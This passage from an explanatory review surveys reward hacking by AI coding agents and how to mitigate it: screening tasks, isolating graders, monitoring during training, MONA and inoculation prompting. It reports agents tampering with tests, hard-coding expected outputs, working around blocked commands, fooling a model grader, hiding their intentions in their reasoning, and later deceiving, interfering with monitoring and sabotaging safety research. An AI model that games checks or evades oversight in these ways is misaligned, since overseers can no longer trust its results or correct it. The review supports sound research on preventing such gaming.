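Developers can find some faults in a task with little effort by running its tests on a trusted solution and on an unchanged copy of the original code. If the task is sound, the trusted solution passes and the unchanged code fails. This check cannot catch a test that is wrong in the same way as the trusted solution. Zhong and colleagues used the same two programs to screen their impossible tasks, where both should fail. Their experiment involved no training, so it supports the check only indirectly.

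Difficulty has a less consistent effect than faults do. Zhong and colleagues found more gaming on tasks whose original versions were easy, whereas *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found more on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a large project, a model must understand the code well even to find a shortcut. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the harder versions made honest work longer but left the shortcuts as easy as before.

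### Graders out of the agent's reach

Many evaluations keep their grading scripts and reference data next to the files that the agent works on. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared this arrangement with a hardened one that restricted access to files, protected the grading code, checked each step and randomized intermediate results. Gaming fell from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference well within chance. Of the individual measures, protecting the grading code and its inputs reduced gaming the most, by 41.5%, and restricting file access alone reduced it by 36.9%.

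This is the strongest evidence for any of the rules, because the change was large and had almost no downside. But the benchmark tested only finished models and counted only exploits that its detection rules recognize. A model in training can make far more attempts. At a rate of 0.8%, a training run with 100,000 attempts would contain 800 gamed ones, and any that earned a reward would teach the model to game more often.

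*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, takes isolation further. Its grader runs the agent's code under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the reward, and it stops the agent's processes before computing the score. If the build fails or some tests do not run, the reward is zero. For tasks about speed, the grader generates new inputs at grading time, so a lookup table like the one for leap years would fail. The developers attacked their own graders while building them, but they do not compare the design with a weaker one.

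### What hardening achieves during training

Results from training suggest that a designer has to keep repairing the check. The Qwen team removed obvious leaks from its programming environments before training and then reviewed how its agents behaved. Agents that tampered with the tests passed 47.3% of the time, 12.7 points below the overall rate, and agents that fitted their code to the visible tests were 8.4 points below it. Shortcuts were not associated with success in these environments, but they may still have helped, because agents may turn to them mainly on tasks they are already failing.

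*The Verification Horizon* nevertheless concludes that hardening in advance is not enough, because agents can find unanticipated shortcuts as they improve. It adds monitoring during training, which Rogero says reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Rogero also says that when the team on an earlier Qwen project blocked some of the commands agents used to reach GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, the agents tried others.

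Model graders need the same kind of repair. *Gaia2* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for AI assistants, used its grader as a reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which caused the language model grading part of the work to accept wrong results. The researchers stopped this by adding a general check on style, but they added it after noticing the exploit and did not test it against others.

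A designer who detects gaming can penalize it, but METR warns that this rewards any gaming that the detector misses. Rogero cites experiments by Baker and others at OpenAI in which models under such a penalty continued to game but wrote reasoning that hid their intentions. METR suggests using the detector to find flaws in the scoring function and then fixing them.

### Approval at each step

Some exploits need several steps, with an early action making a later reward easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for these without detecting them. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training credits an action with the later rewards as well as its own. MONA credits an action at step t only with

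rₜ + aₜ

where aₜ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned up to one point if its tests were correct and up to one point for the share of its tests that the program passed. The figures below illustrate the incentive and don't include discounting.

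| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct and demanding | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests, while MONA neither favours nor discourages them. In the experiment, ordinary training led Gemini 1.5 Flash to write trivial tests and poor programs. In a comparison with ten training runs per method, models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to be a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

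In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone and scored higher than it could have without it. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. The third experiment was a gridworld in which an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. An agent that looked only one step ahead never learned to do this.

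MONA stops working if the approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues scored the rewritten applications by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the hints about nationality returned. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit into a single step, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, an example Farquhar and colleagues give. The leap-year lookup table would earn the same reward under MONA as under ordinary training.

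The drawback of MONA is that an agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that the program AlphaGo made in the board game Go, which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. The three experiments give little idea of how large this drawback is, because the extra reward from ordinary training always came from unwanted behaviour. Poor approval also causes problems. When the researchers added noise to the approval in the gridworld, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well. They recommend better monitoring for today's systems and see MONA as a method for future ones whose strategies people can no longer judge.

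### What else a model learns from gaming

Learning to game tests in training can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and others, a study of a model that learned to game programming tasks during reinforcement learning. According to Rogero, the model then misbehaved much more often in other ways, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* more cautiously reports that these effects appeared in some evaluations. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a designer who checked only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

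A more successful remedy was to tell the model during training that gaming was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still gamed the tasks, but it was following its instructions when it did, and the unwanted behaviour spread less to other situations. One plausible explanation is that without this permission, rewarding the model for gaming also rewards it for ignoring what its developers want. Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why the method works and that later work has found gaps in it. Anthropic's researchers recommend it only in combination with other safeguards.

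Zhong and colleagues tested instructions that told trained models not to game a check, with the aim of reducing gaming. Inoculation prompting instead permits gaming during training to limit what else the model learns from it. It does not repair the reward. A lookup table still earns as much as a correct program, so the model still has no incentive to write the correct program.
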